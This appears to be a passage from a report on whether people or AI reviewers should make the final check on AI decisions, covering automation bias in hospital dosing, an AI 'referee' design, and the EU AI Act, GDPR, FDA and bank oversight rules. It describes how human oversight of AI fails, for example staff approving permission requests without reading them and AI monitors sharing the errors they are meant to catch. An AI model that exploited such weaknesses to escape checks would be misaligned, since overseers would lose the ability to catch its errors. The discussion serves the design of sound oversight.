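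The person making the final check should see the evidence itself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers. The hospital should therefore show the latest kidney result and its date next to the proposed dose, instead of asking the assistant to justify the dose. A program could also check that every test the assistant cites is in the record, which would have exposed the missing muscle test. For the most dangerous drugs, the pharmacist could work out a dose before seeing the assistant's. This takes longer, but it avoids the problem with nurses' double-checks, where the second nurse usually started from the first one's answer.

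AI reviewers can improve a person's check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors judged six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on the average rating from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group saw both cues together, it is unclear which one helped. A green light would mislead the doctor if the three models shared ChatGPT's error.

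Finally, the person must be free to refuse. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports research finding that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If that is right, a doctor who thinks the AI is wrong has a personal reason to accept its advice anyway. The hospital can't change the courts, but it can record the reasons for each refusal and avoid penalising staff for delays.

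The hospital could test whether its pharmacists catch harmful orders by copying Anthropic's method and mixing invented harmful orders into their queue, with a safeguard so that nobody dispenses them. With 50 such orders, it could estimate a catch rate of 80% to within about 11 percentage points.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires developers to design systems it classes as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

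An AI reviewer therefore can't replace the human overseer. But Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every output. The oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and developers can build some of the measures into the system. A hospital could argue that it complies with Article 14 if an AI referee checks every order while a pharmacist handles the doubtful ones and can stop the system. No regulator has had to rule on that argument, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet.

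White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier and delayed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which the law firm Paul Weiss notes include medical devices. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a hospital can't avoid the rules by adding a pharmacist to check the system's output.

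It is also unclear how a hospital would prove that its oversight is effective. Developers who follow official technical standards would be presumed to comply, but most of the standards are unfinished. Only one for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the pharmacist is trained and has a stop button but miss that they approve everything.

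The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and an AI reviewer can't count as one of them. The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

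Even two people may not provide two independent checks. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of them to be the system's operator. If both look at the same match and confidence score, automation bias could lead them to make the same mistake.

### Data protection, drug factories and banks

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data.

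Adding an AI reviewer doesn't satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, because a decision by two AI systems is still solely automated. Token human approval may not satisfy it either, because European data protection authorities expect meaningful review by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A hospital whose pharmacist approved almost every order within seconds could therefore be in breach, though it isn't clear how much scrutiny would be enough.

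The federal rule 21 CFR 211.22 gives an American drug manufacturer's quality control unit the responsibility and authority to approve or reject materials and finished drugs, and the authority to review production records for errors. The rule dates from 1978 and doesn't mention AI. An AI reviewer could read every record and flag problems, but the unit would remain responsible. Kivo, a software vendor, goes further in *The reviewer-agent problem* (2026), stating that the regulations require human oversight when AI helps to review electronic records. This is the company's interpretation, not a regulator's ruling. The wording of 211.22 leaves open whether people could read only the records that an AI had flagged.

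In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked American banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can get the models changed. The review covers the model as a whole and doesn't require a person to check each loan. An AI reviewer could do much of the analysis, but it has no authority of its own to make a bank change a profitable model. Whether bank examiners would accept its work as independent challenge seems to be untested. Guidance is easier to revise than a law, so a bank would have to check which version is in force.

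Some laws leave less room for interpretation. Di Palma and colleagues cite Italy's Law 132 of 2025, which reserves healthcare decisions for medical professionals. An Italian hospital could use an AI reviewer to advise them, but not to decide for them.

### Accountability and protection

One argument for having a person decide is that someone must be accountable for the decision. A doctor can lose a licence or face a lawsuit, and an AI can't. A doctor may also know things that aren't in the record, and some decisions depend on what the patient wants. Di Palma and colleagues point out that a model can predict a treatment's result, but that a good predicted result may be a poor guide if the patient cares more about avoiding the treatment's burdens. This is a strong reason for a person to decide whether a frail patient should have a harsh treatment, but a much weaker reason for a person to check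 every antibiotic dose against the known limit for the patient's kidney function.

The opposing argument is that a signature protects nobody if the person signs without checking. Anthropic's study supports this, and a hospital that relied on such a signature might also neglect better safeguards. People can also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The trial used written cases and a model that is now old, but the result suggests that giving a person the final say can make decisions worse.

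A hospital can accept much of both arguments, because people can be accountable for a system without checking every output. A chief pharmacist could answer for the referee's rules, its threshold and its error rate in a random sample of approved orders. This works only if the pharmacist has the authority to suspend the system, and someone must still be responsible to the patient when it fails.

A person should make the final check if the law requires it, if the decision depends on the patient's wishes, or if the record is incomplete or contradictory. For other dangerous decisions, the hospital should require human approval if tests show that its staff catch errors the referee misses. The referee should still check these cases, since a person's approval is weak evidence that an order is safe.

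Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its study gives little support for doing this one command at a time. But the study didn't test review of a single important change by someone with the evidence in view and time to read it, which is a very different task from answering the fiftieth permission request of the day.
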